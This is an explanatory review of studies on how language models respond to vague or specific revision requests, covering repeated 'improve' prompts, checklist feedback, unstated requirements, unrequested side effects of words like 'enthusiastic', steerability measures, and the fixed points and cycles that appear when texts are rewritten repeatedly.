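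One reason to doubt the exact size of the gap is the wording of the prompts. The paper's main text gives the open prompts as "This solution can be better. Improve it", but its appendix, which is presented as a list of the exact strings, has "This solution is good, improve it." If the appendix is correct, the open prompts told Llama that its first solutions were good, when 93% of them were wrong, while the request to elaborate contained no praise. Praise might discourage a model from changing its answer. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the alternative-method prompt also contained no praise and did badly.

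The other concern is the grading. Llama 3.1 8B finished ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 on olympiad problems, which is odd because Llama is by far the weaker model. Gemini graded all twelve attempts at a problem together, with the reference solution in view. It gave Llama's reasoning an average of only 3.7 out of 10 at the last turn, so many of the answers it accepted must have come with poor arguments. People would need to check a sample of the grades before relying on the 0.82.

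### "Refine" is not quite "improve"

"Refine" had a different effect from the other two open instructions, though Javaji and colleagues chose the three partly to check that small changes of wording wouldn't matter. The table shows what percentage of the phrases in each idea's final version were new.

| Model | "More novel" | "More practical" | "Improve" | "Make it better" | "Refine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
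| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 | 83 | 80 | 77 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81 | 75 | 72 | 57 | 50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62 | 58 | 49 | 56 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

"Refine" produced the least new wording in all four models and the smallest changes in meaning from one turn to the next. By the last turn, Claude's ideas were changing by 0.07 per turn with "refine" and 0.17 with "make it better".

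The effect of a word in a prompt on a model's output is sometimes called its operational semantics, to distinguish it from what people take the word to mean. For "refine", the two are fairly close. People refine something that is already mostly right by making small adjustments. So unlike "improve", "refine" suggests how much to change, although it doesn't name a quality.

The small changes prompted by "refine" may be a handicap when the first attempt is wrong, because they will usually leave a faulty proof faulty. After eleven rounds of "refine", Llama got at most 8 of 50 math problems right, compared with about 22 for "make it better". A difference this large is unlikely to be luck.

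The pattern does not fully hold for code. Claude's programs grew to 44 times their original length with both "refine" and "make it better", compared with 24 times with "improve". Javaji and colleagues also write that "refine" gave the most logically sound code, but the evidence they cite is a rise in Claude's score from 5.00 to 5.19 on a ten-point scale, and their published instructions for judging code cover only readability and over-engineering.

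Wording matters in one-off requests too. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions, had a model write ten variants of each, and scored one model's answers to all 132,000 prompts. Instructions that used technical terms ("validate function parameters" rather than "check the inputs") or spelled out an action ("compare and contrast") tended to get high scores that varied less between variants. The variants included typos and irrelevant background, so they differed in more than word choice. Scores were also capped at 100, so answers that average near the top can't vary much, which probably explains some of the link between high and stable scores. Still, when the researchers rewrote prompts to include technical terms and explicit directions, the variation in coding scores fell by 40.7%.

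### Why the code stopped working

Claude and gpt-oss-20b did best on the coding tests in the first turn, before anyone had asked for an improvement. In one set of runs, Claude passed 90%. Pass rates then fell steeply, often to almost nothing by the fourth turn. Javaji and colleagues attribute this to over-engineering and advise users to stop or restart if a correct program doesn't appear early.

The design of the experiment is another possible reason. From the second turn onwards, the prompt contained only the model's previous answer and the instruction. The researchers deliberately left out the original problem to see how a model performs without being reminded of the task. But tests for coding problems often require a function with a certain name, or a result stored in a certain variable, and without the problem, neither a model nor a programmer could tell which names were safe to change.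 In one run that the paper describes turn by turn, the fifth version failed because the name `plot_solution` was no longer defined.

The collapse also affected runs with specific instructions, including those in which Claude started at 90% and was told to make the code faster. So it isn't evidence that vague requests in particular ruin code. To separate the effects, someone would have to repeat the experiment with the problem statement included at every turn. In an ordinary chat the original request stays in the conversation, so users would probably see a milder decline.

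Ideas and proofs can be easier to revise without the original prompt, because a written idea makes sense without its keyword and a solution often restates the problem. Even so, the missing instructions may have distorted the results. The first idea had a 200-word limit that later prompts didn't repeat, so ideas may have grown longer partly because the model could no longer see the limit.

The difference in code length is better evidence in favour of specific directions, since no run included the problem statement. After twelve turns, Claude's programs were 10 times their original length when the instruction asked for readability and 14 times when it asked for speed, compared with 24 to 44 times for the open requests. Readability scores for gpt-oss-20b rose from 8.6 to 9.1 when readability was the goal.

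In the same turn-by-turn run, Llama was repeatedly prompted to "make it better" while working on a program that drew a set of charts. It spent most of its eleven revisions making the program faster by storing labels in advance and trimming loops, although nobody had mentioned speed. The program passed its tests in ten of the twelve turns, but its readability score fell from 8 to 2. A single run can't show that Llama generally takes "better" to mean "faster".

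### Newer models and a hidden checklist

In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of request on stronger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all of which have since had successors. They used 1,000 problems from 11 fields, such as law exams, humanities essays and mathematics. Each problem came with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions for judging the answer, and a model passed only if its answer satisfied every one.

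Models had up to five turns. In the open condition, they revised their answers without feedback and could stop when they judged the answer finished. In the guided condition, each prompt after the first listed the checklist items the last answer had failed. The table gives the percentage of problems passed. It also includes a third condition, which the researchers ran on only two models, where the model received the whole checklist but was not told which items it had failed.

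| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, checklist shown | Fifth turn, failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | not run | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | not run | 98.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

Without feedback, scores barely changed. The largest gain among the 34 models was 2.6 points, and many models got slightly worse. Law was a partial exception, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 5.0.

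The guided results are less impressive than they look, because the feedback came from the same checklist used for grading. Telling a model exactly which items it failed, five times, should raise its score. The condition in which Gemini saw the checklist but had to find its own failures is more informative. Its pass rate more than doubled, which suggests that it could do most of the revising and had mainly lacked the grading criteria.

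The all-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the jump. Suppose a checklist has 9.9 items, the average, and an answer satisfies each one independently with probability *p*. The pass rate is then *p*^9.9, so a rise from 31.3% to 75.8% requires *p* to rise only from about 0.89 to 0.97. Real checklist items aren't independent, but the calculation suggests that Gemini already met most of the checklist by default, and that seeing it helped with the last few items.

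Lee and colleagues also tried giving models only half of the checklist items as feedback. The models fixed the items in the feedback but made little progress on the rest. Similarly, a customer who asks a model to make a complaint email more polite may get back an email that is still missing the order number.

It is unclear how far this applies to everyday editing. A bar-exam answer has a marking scheme even if the model isn't shown it, but someone who asks for a better email may have no definite criteria for the model to miss.

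### When a specific direction does worse

In both experiments, there was usually something for the specific instructions to improve. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started instead with ten short C and Java programs that they had checked and found free of security flaws. They asked GPT-4o to revise each program ten times with four kinds of prompt, then counted the flaws in the results.

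| Request | Flaws found | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it more efficient | 124 | 37 |
| "Make it better" and similar | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

The open request led to about half as many new security flaws as the request for efficiency, and fewer than half as many as the request for features. Neither of those specific requests mentioned security. An open request can therefore be safer than a specific request for the wrong thing.

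Asking for security gave the lowest count, but the programs still ended up less secure than they began, and only 27% of these revisions brought a net improvement. This is less surprising than Shukla and colleagues suggest, because the programs started with no known flaws, and such a program can only stay the same or get worse on their measure. The request to "identify and fix any potential security issues" implies that there are some, and the model added extra layers of encryption and validation that had faults of their own when it should have returned the program unchanged.

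### Requirements nobody stated

A prompt can also be specific about some things and silent about others, as the long prompts that developers write for applications usually are. Yang and colleagues studied partly specified prompts and found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements almost perfectly, but this figure depends on which requirements they chose. They took some from prompts that developers had published, had a model brainstorm others, and derived the rest from an analysis of mistakes by smaller models. Each requirement on the final list either came from a developer's prompt or was judged important by at least one of three people. One requirement was that explanations of code define any jargon, and another was that travel advice mention visas.

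Without being told to, models met 65.2% of the requirements from developers' own prompts, but only 21.5% of those derived from mistakes. Part of that gap is expected, since a list of mistakes will contain things that models tend to get wrong. But the results still suggest that developers use much of their prompts to ask for what they would have got anyway. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, met 44.7% of unstated requirements, somewhat more than Llama 3.3 70B.

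These defaults could change when an unrelated part of the prompt changed. Performance on stated requirements also varied, but typically because another requirement conflicted with them. After the researchers removed the conflicting requirements, the standard deviation across prompts was only 0.8 percentage points for stated requirements but still between 7 and 8 for unstated ones.

Model updates had a similar effect. Most made little difference or improved results, but 5.9% of unstated requirements got worse by more than 20% after an update, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. A developer who relies on a model's default behavior may lose it without changing the prompt, and may not notice, because people seldom test for requirements they never wrote down.

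### The cost of stating everything

Writing every requirement into the prompt makes a vague request specific, but models tend to miss some requirements when the list is long. Yang and colleagues tested prompts with 1, 5, 10 and 19 requirements. Models met a single requirement 98.7% of the time on average. With 19, GPT-4o met an average of 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%.

Some of the loss came from conflicts between requirements. In about 11% of pairs, stating one requirement reduced performance on the other by more than five points. For instance, asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow made models less likely to describe how the code handled errors. Performance also dropped sharply in cases without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o almost always used analogies and examples when that was the only requirement, but the rate fell by 81.3% when the prompt listed 18 others.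 The researchers attributed this to models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

The same pattern appeared in tests that added health advice and lesson planning, where performance fell from 95.0% with one requirement to 78.5% with 19. Results were similar for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model. Current models can probably handle longer lists, but the trade-off would remain as long as adding a requirement makes a model worse at meeting the others.

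That trade-off can be written down. Let *s*(*N*) be the average rate at which a model meets a stated requirement when the prompt contains *N* of them, and let *u* be the rate at which it would meet a new requirement unasked. Adding the new one as number *N* raises the total number of requirements met only if

*s*(*N*) − *u* > (*N* − 1) × (*s*(*N* − 1) − *s*(*N*)).

The left side is the gain on the new requirement, and the right side is the loss on all the others. GPT-4o's figures fall by 13.7 points as the number of requirements rises from 1 to 19. If the decline is steady, each added requirement lowers them by about 0.76 points. A fifth requirement is then worth stating if the model would otherwise meet it less than about 93% of the time, and a nineteenth if the model would otherwise meet it less than about 71% of the time.

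So a short prompt benefits from stating almost any requirement that the model doesn't already meet reliably, while a long prompt is better without those the model usually meets anyway. The calculation treats all requirements as equally important, which they rarely are. A travel company might want the visa warning in the prompt even if the model then uses slightly fewer analogies.

Someone editing one email can read the result, see that it is too long and say so in the next message. A developer can't do this for a prompt that has to work on thousands of inputs that nobody will check. Yang and colleagues therefore built a program that searches for the best subset of requirements to state. Starting from prompts with 19 requirements, it raised average performance by 3.8% and cut the length of the prompts by more than 40%, mostly by dropping requirements that the model met by default, including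 77% of those about format. A second program, which rewrote the prompts by putting the requirements in a more logical order, merging related ones and sometimes dropping some, did slightly better, with a gain of 5.8%. Both programs also improved a published prompt for building websites, although even the better result met only 53.5% of the prompt's 25 requirements.

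## Unrequested changes that come with naming a quality

Asking a model for a particular quality usually works better than asking it to "make it better", but it can also change qualities the user didn't mention. These changes are called side effects. For example, someone who asks for a more enthusiastic newsletter probably expects more energy and a few exclamation marks, but not less accuracy.

In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) looked for side effects by comparing a word's actual effect on a model's output, called its operational semantics, with the effect people expect. For "enthusiastic", the operational semantics is the difference between what the model writes when asked for "an article about cats" and when asked for "an enthusiastic article about cats". A word's operational semantics can differ between models.

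### Turning a word into a vector

The word lists in the study produced 27,084 pairs of a requested quality and a possible side effect. Testing every pair on 100 texts would have taken 2.7 million comparisons, so the researchers first needed a cheap way to guess which pairs were worth testing. They computed a vector, or list of numbers, for each word *w*:

**v**(*w*) = ∇ₑ log *p*(*o*(*w*) | *x*₀)

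- *x*₀ is a plain prompt that doesn't contain the word, such as an instruction to edit a response.
- *o*(*w*) is the text the model produced when the prompt did contain the word, for example an instruction to edit the response to be more enthusiastic.
- *p*(*o*(*w*) | *x*₀) is the probability that the model would produce that same text from the plain prompt. The formula uses its logarithm, which is easier to work with because the probability of a long text is tiny.
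- **e**, the subscript of ∇, is the list of numbers that represents one token of the plain prompt inside the model. (It is also an embedding, but of a single token.)
- ∇ₑ is the gradient. It has one entry for each number in **e**, which gives the rate at which the log probability rises as that number increases.

Suppose **e** had only two numbers. If raising the first by 0.01 increased the log probability by 0.03, and raising the second by 0.01 reduced it by 0.04, the gradient would be (3, −4). Moving the plain prompt slightly in this direction would increase the probability of the enthusiastic text the most, so it roughly substitutes for adding the word. The researchers averaged each word's gradient over 100 prompts.

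### Comparing the vectors with people's expectations

Two words whose vectors point the same way should change a text in similar ways. Jones and colleagues counted two words as similar if the cosine between their vectors was at least 0.93 for Mistral 7B or at least 0.98 for Llama 3 8B.

The researchers then asked ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge 1,260 pairs whose vectors were very similar or very dissimilar. In a typical question, someone was told to edit prose to be more professional and it became more disrespectful, and the workers said whether that was expected, unexpected or neither. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers kept an answer only if all three agreed. They also built a second, cheaper reference by putting similar questions to GPT-4.

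If two words had similar vectors but people called the change unexpected, the pair was a candidate side effect. If people expected a change but the vectors were dissimilar, the model might not make that change, as when it is asked for a "thorough" text but doesn't add detail.

Finally, the researchers tested a sample of these mismatches on real outputs. For each one, the model did 100 new tasks with and without the word, and GPT-4 judged which text had more of the unrequested quality. They needed this test because cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which quality leads to the other. "Enthusiastic" and "dishonest" could have similar vectors because a model asked for dishonesty writes breathless hype, which wouldn't show that a model asked for enthusiasm writes falsehoods.

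### "Enthusiastic" and "dishonest"

The models were asked to write articles, memos and similar pieces in some tasks, and to edit their own answers to ethical questions in others.

| Model | Task | Requested quality | Side effect | Texts with more of it, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Writing | Enthusiastic | Dishonest | 97 |
| Llama 3 8B | Writing | Playful | Harmful | 95 |
| Llama 3 8B | Editing | Humorous | Demeaning | 99 |
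| Llama 3 8B | Editing | Enthusiastic | Unpleasant | 75 |
| Mistral 7B | Writing | Witty | Disrespectful | 98 |
| Mistral 7B | Editing | Supportive of freedom | Manipulative | 85 |

(The paper's text gives 100% for "humorous" and "demeaning", but its detailed results show 99 and one case where the judge chose neither text.)

The vectors were useful for finding such pairs. Among mismatches based on the human answers, the predicted side effect appeared in an average of 86% of Llama's edits and 80% of its written pieces. When the researchers chose pairs from the human answers alone, the rates were 43% and 48%. Those lower rates are roughly what would result if the words had no consistent effect, because a judge choosing at random would pick the right text half the time, less any ties.

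The 97% means that GPT-4 nearly always judged the enthusiastic article more dishonest than the plain one, and a slight exaggeration would be enough for that. In one example, Llama announced that the James Webb Space Telescope had made a "groundbreaking discovery" of water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars, which astronomers have known about for decades. The writing prompts also told the model to make each piece "maximally" enthusiastic, or maximally whatever other quality was named, so an ordinary request for a bit more enthusiasm would probably have a smaller effect on honesty.

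The study may also overstate how surprising its results are. Its instructions told workers to label a change "unexpected" if it made the text insulting, angry or hateful, so a worker who thought jokes often insult people had no way to record that. The editing tasks included questions about prison labour and elective amputation, and a person told to be funny about those might well write something demeaning too. Jones and colleagues asked people what they expected from an edit, but didn't have them make the edits themselves for comparison.

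GPT-4's judging seems more reliable. On 200 examples, it agreed with the majority of three human judges 84% of the time, compared with 91% for an individual human judge. However, these examples covered only two pairs of words.

Both models were small and already available in 2024. Current chatbots may have weaker or different side effects. Computing the vectors requires access to a model's weights, which companies often keep private, but anyone can run the final comparison on any chatbot.

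### Two ways to miss a target

Jones and colleagues could show that an unrequested quality had changed, but not by how much compared with the requested one. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured both changes on the same scale in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They defined steerability as how reliably a model can satisfy a wide range of specific goals.

Their framework gives each text a position in a space of measurable qualities. They used four: length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty and formality. Simple formulas calculate each score. Reading difficulty, for example, is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the US school year needed to follow a text:

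grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the formality score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. The researchers rescaled the score for every quality to run from 0 to 1, based on its range in about 8,300 news articles, Reddit posts, book chapters and plot summaries.

A request has a starting point **z**₀ (the original text), a target **z**\* (what the user wants) and an end point **ẑ** (the rewrite). The steering error is the straight-line distance between the target and the rewrite, and it has two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, from moving too little or too far, divided by the distance requested. The second part, called orthogonality in the paper and the side-effect share here, is the error at right angles to the request, divided by the distance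 the text moved.

For example, a user might want to raise a text's reading difficulty from 0.3 to 0.7 while keeping its formality at 0.4. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.8.

- The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41.
- The user asked for a rise of 0.4 in difficulty and got 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.
- The text moved by √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 in total, of which 0.4 was in formality, so the side-effect share is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

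On the original scales, the user wanted to go from about grade 6 to grade 10, and the rewrite reached grade 9. That is fairly close, and it would have passed a test that checked only reading difficulty. But formality also rose from 52 to 63, on a scale where nearly all the source texts fall between 40 and 69.

### Qualities that move together

Chang and colleagues gave models 2,048 rewriting requests, each naming three of the four qualities. They also told the models not to change anything else, even if the result sounded unnatural. They tested several families of models, up to GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models were generally better at making changes of the requested size. In the Llama 3.1 family, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.455 for the 70-billion one. The side-effect share hardly improved, and the best median, from Llama 3.3 70B, was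 0.718.

That figure probably overstates unrequested changes, because the measure also counts wrong proportions as side effects. Suppose someone asks for difficulty and length to rise by 0.3 each, and the model raises difficulty by 0.4 and length by 0.1. The side-effect share is 0.51, even though both changes are in the requested direction and nothing else has changed.

Better evidence comes from requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked to make easy, informal texts harder to read, it tended to make them more formal as well. It also did worse when asked to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions (median steering error 0.535) than in the same direction (0.404). GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed a similar gap.

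A model can make text more formal without making it harder to read. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to make a casual Reddit post more formal but easier to read. It turned "i know x from high school" into a sentence about "the individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". The average word went from 1.1 syllables to 1.7, which alone adds about seven school grades to the reading level. A version with extra training also used longer words, but made up for them by cutting the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5.

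More detailed prompts helped models get the size of a change right but did little to reduce side effects. Taking the best of several attempts worked better. The best of four rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B had a lower median error than a single attempt by GPT-4.1 (0.404 against 0.429). Small models can therefore produce well-targeted rewrites, but seldom on the first try. But choosing the best attempt requires an exact target to measure against, which someone editing an email rarely has.

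### What reinforcement learning repaired

The extra training was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earn a high reward. A lower steering error earned a higher reward. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on only difficulty and formality, with each request naming one of them. The table shows average results on texts not used in training.

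| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained only to avoid side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full error reduced it by 60%, almost entirely because the model got much closer to the requested amount of change. The side-effect share did not improve. (The paper's text describes a fall to 0.121, but in its table that number belongs to the best of 128 attempts.)

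The untrained model's low side-effect share is a little misleading. A model that leaves a text alone gets a miscalibration near 1, and this one returned 13.2% of the texts word for word, which introduces no side effects. If those copies all scored zero, the remaining texts averaged about 0.17, so training left side effects roughly unchanged while making the model do far more of what the prompts asked.

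Rewarding only the absence of side effects nearly eliminated them, but average miscalibration was 1.463, which is worse than returning every text unchanged.

Chang and colleagues also report that training made the two qualities easier to control separately. Training did close the gap in side-effect share between requests to move the qualities in the same direction and requests to move them in opposite directions, but mainly by making the results of same-direction requests worse. The share for same-direction requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the share for opposite-direction requests fell from 0.330 to 0.317.

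The measured changes can depend heavily on the formulas, as one of the trained model's rewrites shows. Told to make a news story much more informal, the model wrote "So like Natalia Kills is just totally getting roasted on Twitter right now" and continued in that style. The share of interjections rose from 0.1% to 7.4%, which lowers the formality score. The rambling sentences also raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6. That counts as a side effect, though few readers would find the new version harder to follow.

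### "Professional", "polished" and "high-quality"

People often ask for text that is more professional, polished or high-quality. The two studies provide little direct evidence about these words, so most of what follows is inference.

Jones and colleagues tested "professional" in only a few pairs. The workers expected professional writing to be terser, but it was terser than the plain version in only 44 of 100 pieces by Llama and 42 of 100 by Mistral. The word made Mistral's pieces more persuasive in 66 of 100 cases.

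Professional writing is usually fairly formal, and models tend to raise formality and reading difficulty together. So "make it more professional" will probably make many emails harder to read. A model might turn "I have emailed you twice and nobody has answered" into "My previous correspondence remains unanswered". Both sentences have 13 syllables, but the second has five words rather than nine, and its Flesch–Kincaid grade is 17 rather than 5. (The formula is crude for single sentences, but the direction seems right.)

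Jones and colleagues did not include "polished" in their word lists, but the study of social media posts included requests for a more polished version. That study's rewrites often changed which side a post took, whereas a user might expect polishing to leave the content alone, since the word suggests finishing touches, much as "refine" does. The rates reported above combine these requests with the study's others, so they don't show the effect of "polished" by itself.

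"High-quality" specifies almost no particular quality. Chang and colleagues used "make it higher-quality" and similar phrases as deliberately vague prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, then scored the results against randomly chosen targets that the model had not been shown. The scores measure how far the model's default rewrites were from those targets, but not in what direction the phrase changes a text.

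Someone who wants a professional email that is still easy to read could ask for "more formal, but with short sentences and everyday words". Models make more errors when asked to combine qualities that don't usually go together, so the result needs checking. A developer who plans to put "professional" in a system prompt can first have the model edit a hundred typical emails with and without the word, then compare the two sets for length, warmth and reading grade.

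## What happens when the request is repeated

A preference too small to notice in one edit can become obvious after ten. Suppose that each time a model edits an email, it closes 10% of the remaining gap between the email's formality and the model's preferred level. A reader could easily attribute the first edit's change to chance, but ten edits close 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of the original gap. Researchers therefore feed a model's revision back to it repeatedly with the same request and track how the text changes.

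Repeating the request also shows whether the model ever stops editing. A single reply can't show whether the model would edit any text, however good. If the model eventually returns a text unchanged, that text counts as finished under that prompt. If it never does, the request alone is enough to produce edits, whatever state the text is in.

### Fixed points, cycles and attractors

Call the original text *T*₀ and the version after *n* rounds *T*ₙ. Each version is the model's revision of the one before:

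*T*ₙ₊₁ = *R*(*T*ₙ)

*R* is the model with its prompt and settings. An exact fixed point is a text *T* that the model returns character for character, so *R*(*T*) = *T*. In a cycle, the model reproduces an earlier version after two or more rounds, as when it changes "begin" to "start" and then back. An attractor is a text, or a kind of text, that many different starting texts approach.

Suppose a model sees only the latest version, always gives the same reply to the same input, and never exceeds some maximum length. The length limit means it can produce only finitely many texts, so it must eventually produce one a second time. From then on, it repeats the same loop forever. A loop of one text is an exact fixed point. This reasoning doesn't establish how many rounds it takes to reach the loop or whether the texts in it are any good.

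Chatbots usually break the second condition, because they choose words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the model picks the most probable word every time, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable words more often. Because of this randomness, a finished text may still gain a hyphen or lose a comma. Researchers therefore also define approximate fixed points, where only small changes remain.

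### Fifty abstracts, ten rounds each

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, found that GPT-5.5 settles quickly when it revises scientific abstracts, the summary paragraphs at the top of research papers. They took 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and had the model revise each one ten times, showing it only the paper's title and the latest version. They measured each edit by its normalised edit distance:

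Δₙ = (single-character edits needed to turn *T*ₙ into *T*ₙ₊₁) / (length of the longer version)

Changing "colour" to "color" deletes one of six letters, so Δ is 1/6, or about 0.17. An abstract reached an approximate fixed point when two rounds in a row each had a Δ below 0.02 and changed the word count by less than 3%. In a 1,500-character abstract, the Δ limit allows fewer than 30 character edits a round.

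| Abstracts | Temperature | Reached an exact fixed point | Average rounds to exact | Average rounds to approximate | Average Δ in last round | Unchanged in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from 2025 | Default | 94% | 4.66 | 2.42 | 0.0055 | 56% |
| 50 from 2025 | 0 | 100% | 2.60 | 1.38 | 0.0003 | 92% |
| 15 from 2020 | 0 | 100% | 3.00 | 1.67 | 0.0010 | 80% |

Every abstract reached an approximate fixed point, but the exact fixed points didn't always last. At the default temperature, GPT-5.5 returned 94% of the abstracts unchanged at least once, but only 56% in the tenth round. So it edited 19 of the 50 abstracts after returning them unchanged in an earlier round. This happened to four abstracts even at temperature 0, presumably because the same input doesn't always give exactly the same output on a company's servers.

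The average edit at the default temperature shrank along a curve that Wu and colleagues fitted with the formula

Δₙ ≈ *A* e^(−*kn*) + *c*, with *A* = 0.0585, *k* = 0.923 and *c* = 0.0070.

*A* is the part of the first edit that will fade, *k* sets how fast it fades, and *c* is the level at which the edits flatten out. The fading part shrinks to about 40% of its previous size each round, since e^(−0.923) ≈ 0.40. For the first four rounds (*n* = 0, 1, 2 and 3), the formula predicts edits of about 0.066, 0.030, 0.016 and 0.011. In a 1,500-character abstract, that is roughly 98 character edits, then 45, 24 and 16, with about 10 per round once the curve levels off.

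The fit is close (*R*² = 0.990), but a curve with three adjustable numbers will fit almost any set of ten averages that drops fast and then flattens. Edits in the last round averaged 0.0055, below the supposed floor of 0.0070. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the curve as a physical law or as evidence that the model is optimising an explicit objective.

The main limitation is that the prompt was not fully open. It asked for better "clarity, coherence, conciseness, and scientific writing quality" and told the model to preserve every claim, method and number. It also told the model to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid needless synonyms. A model that follows those instructions will make small edits and then stop, and the experiment has no run without them. In Huber and Niklaus's study, Llama's single-round revisions of student essays come to about 0.65 on this scale,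 ten times the figure for GPT-5.5's first edit. The essays were rougher than conference abstracts and Llama was an older model, but the instruction to keep optimal sentences probably accounts for some of the gap.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the settled versions were better. A Gemini model compared the original, the first revision and the tenth for ten abstracts, all from the temperature 0 runs. It chose the tenth every time and gave it an average of 5.0 out of 5 for clarity, conciseness and scientific style, up from 4.0, 3.9 and 3.5 for the original. It gave all three versions full marks for technical accuracy. The sample is small, and the perfect scores suggest that the scoring was lenient. The model also scored two qualities that the prompt had named, so the result is stronger evidence that GPT-5.5 followed the prompt than that it made the abstracts better overall.

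### Requests that never let the text rest

A model asked repeatedly to paraphrase a text has to keep changing it, because a paraphrase identical to its source is a failure. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. The texts mostly alternated between two groups of near-identical versions, one in the odd rounds and one in the even rounds, instead of drifting further away or settling on one wording.

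The periodicity score is 1 minus the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. The models scored between 0.60 (Llama 3 70B) and 0.86 (Qwen2.5 7B) on English sentences.

In a follow-up test, the prompt showed the model its last two versions and asked for something different from both, and the cycle lengthened from two steps to three. The model therefore seems to have only a few wordings that it rates as natural for a given sentence. The request rules out the current one, and the next best is often the version before it.

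Wang and colleagues also tried the open request "Please polish the following text" on whole paragraphs with GPT-4o mini. Polishing scored 0.86, compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing the same paragraphs. A high score could mean either a cycle or a fixed point, since a text that never changes also matches the version from two rounds ago. But the researchers also report alternation in their plots of the polished versions, and the average distance of 0.14 between versions two rounds apart is far more change than in Wu and colleagues' abstracts. GPT-4o mini is older and weaker than GPT-5.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

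The cycles persisted at higher temperatures, with prompts chosen at random from a set of four, and in chains that switched between four different models. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after every round only lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73. Swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

Later work supports and qualifies this finding. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) ran 50 rounds of rephrasing on the opening sentences of 450 documents. When the models always took the most probable word, the text typically stopped changing or began cycling through a few versions within a few rounds. Qwen2.5 7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Given the same sentence, Llama 3.1 8B alternated between describing a story that commences with a prologue and a narrative that begins with one.

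With random word choice, the models kept producing new sentences for much longer. Geng and colleagues counted only exact repeats, while Wang and colleagues, who found cycles at high temperatures, looked for close resemblance after choosing the most probable of ten candidates in each round. The two findings are compatible because a chain can keep producing new sentences that are all worded similarly.

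A text's meaning can change in the early rounds of paraphrasing. One of Wang and colleagues' sample texts is an enthusiastic paragraph claiming that goods from all over the world are "made right here on our shores" in Australia. In the first paraphrase, the goods are merely available in Australia. Every later version they print keeps the error, because the model is given only the previous version, not the original. The claim that Australia is the best country in the world survives two rounds, becomes "one of the finest places" in the third and is never fully restored. For most of the models, similarity to the original fell in the first round and changed little after that.

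### Looser tasks pull harder

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) introduced the method of looking for attractors in chains of model outputs. They borrowed it from research on human culture, in which psychologists study what a story turns into as it passes from one person to the next. They ran 50-step chains using six models, 20 human-written texts and three tasks: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. At every step they measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

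For each quality, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of a chain from the value at the start:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

If *s* is between −1 and 1, running the chain repeatedly leads to the value *I* / (1 − *s*), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − |*s*|. Suppose *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The attractor is at 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, with a strength of 0.8. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends its first chain at 0.3. A text that starts at 0.5 stays there.

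"Continue" produced the strongest attractors, "take inspiration" weaker ones and "rephrase" the weakest. The pattern was the same in a further experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction gave. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three qualities and quickly dropped to almost nothing. On average, texts shrank with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B and grew with GPT-4o mini and Mixtral.

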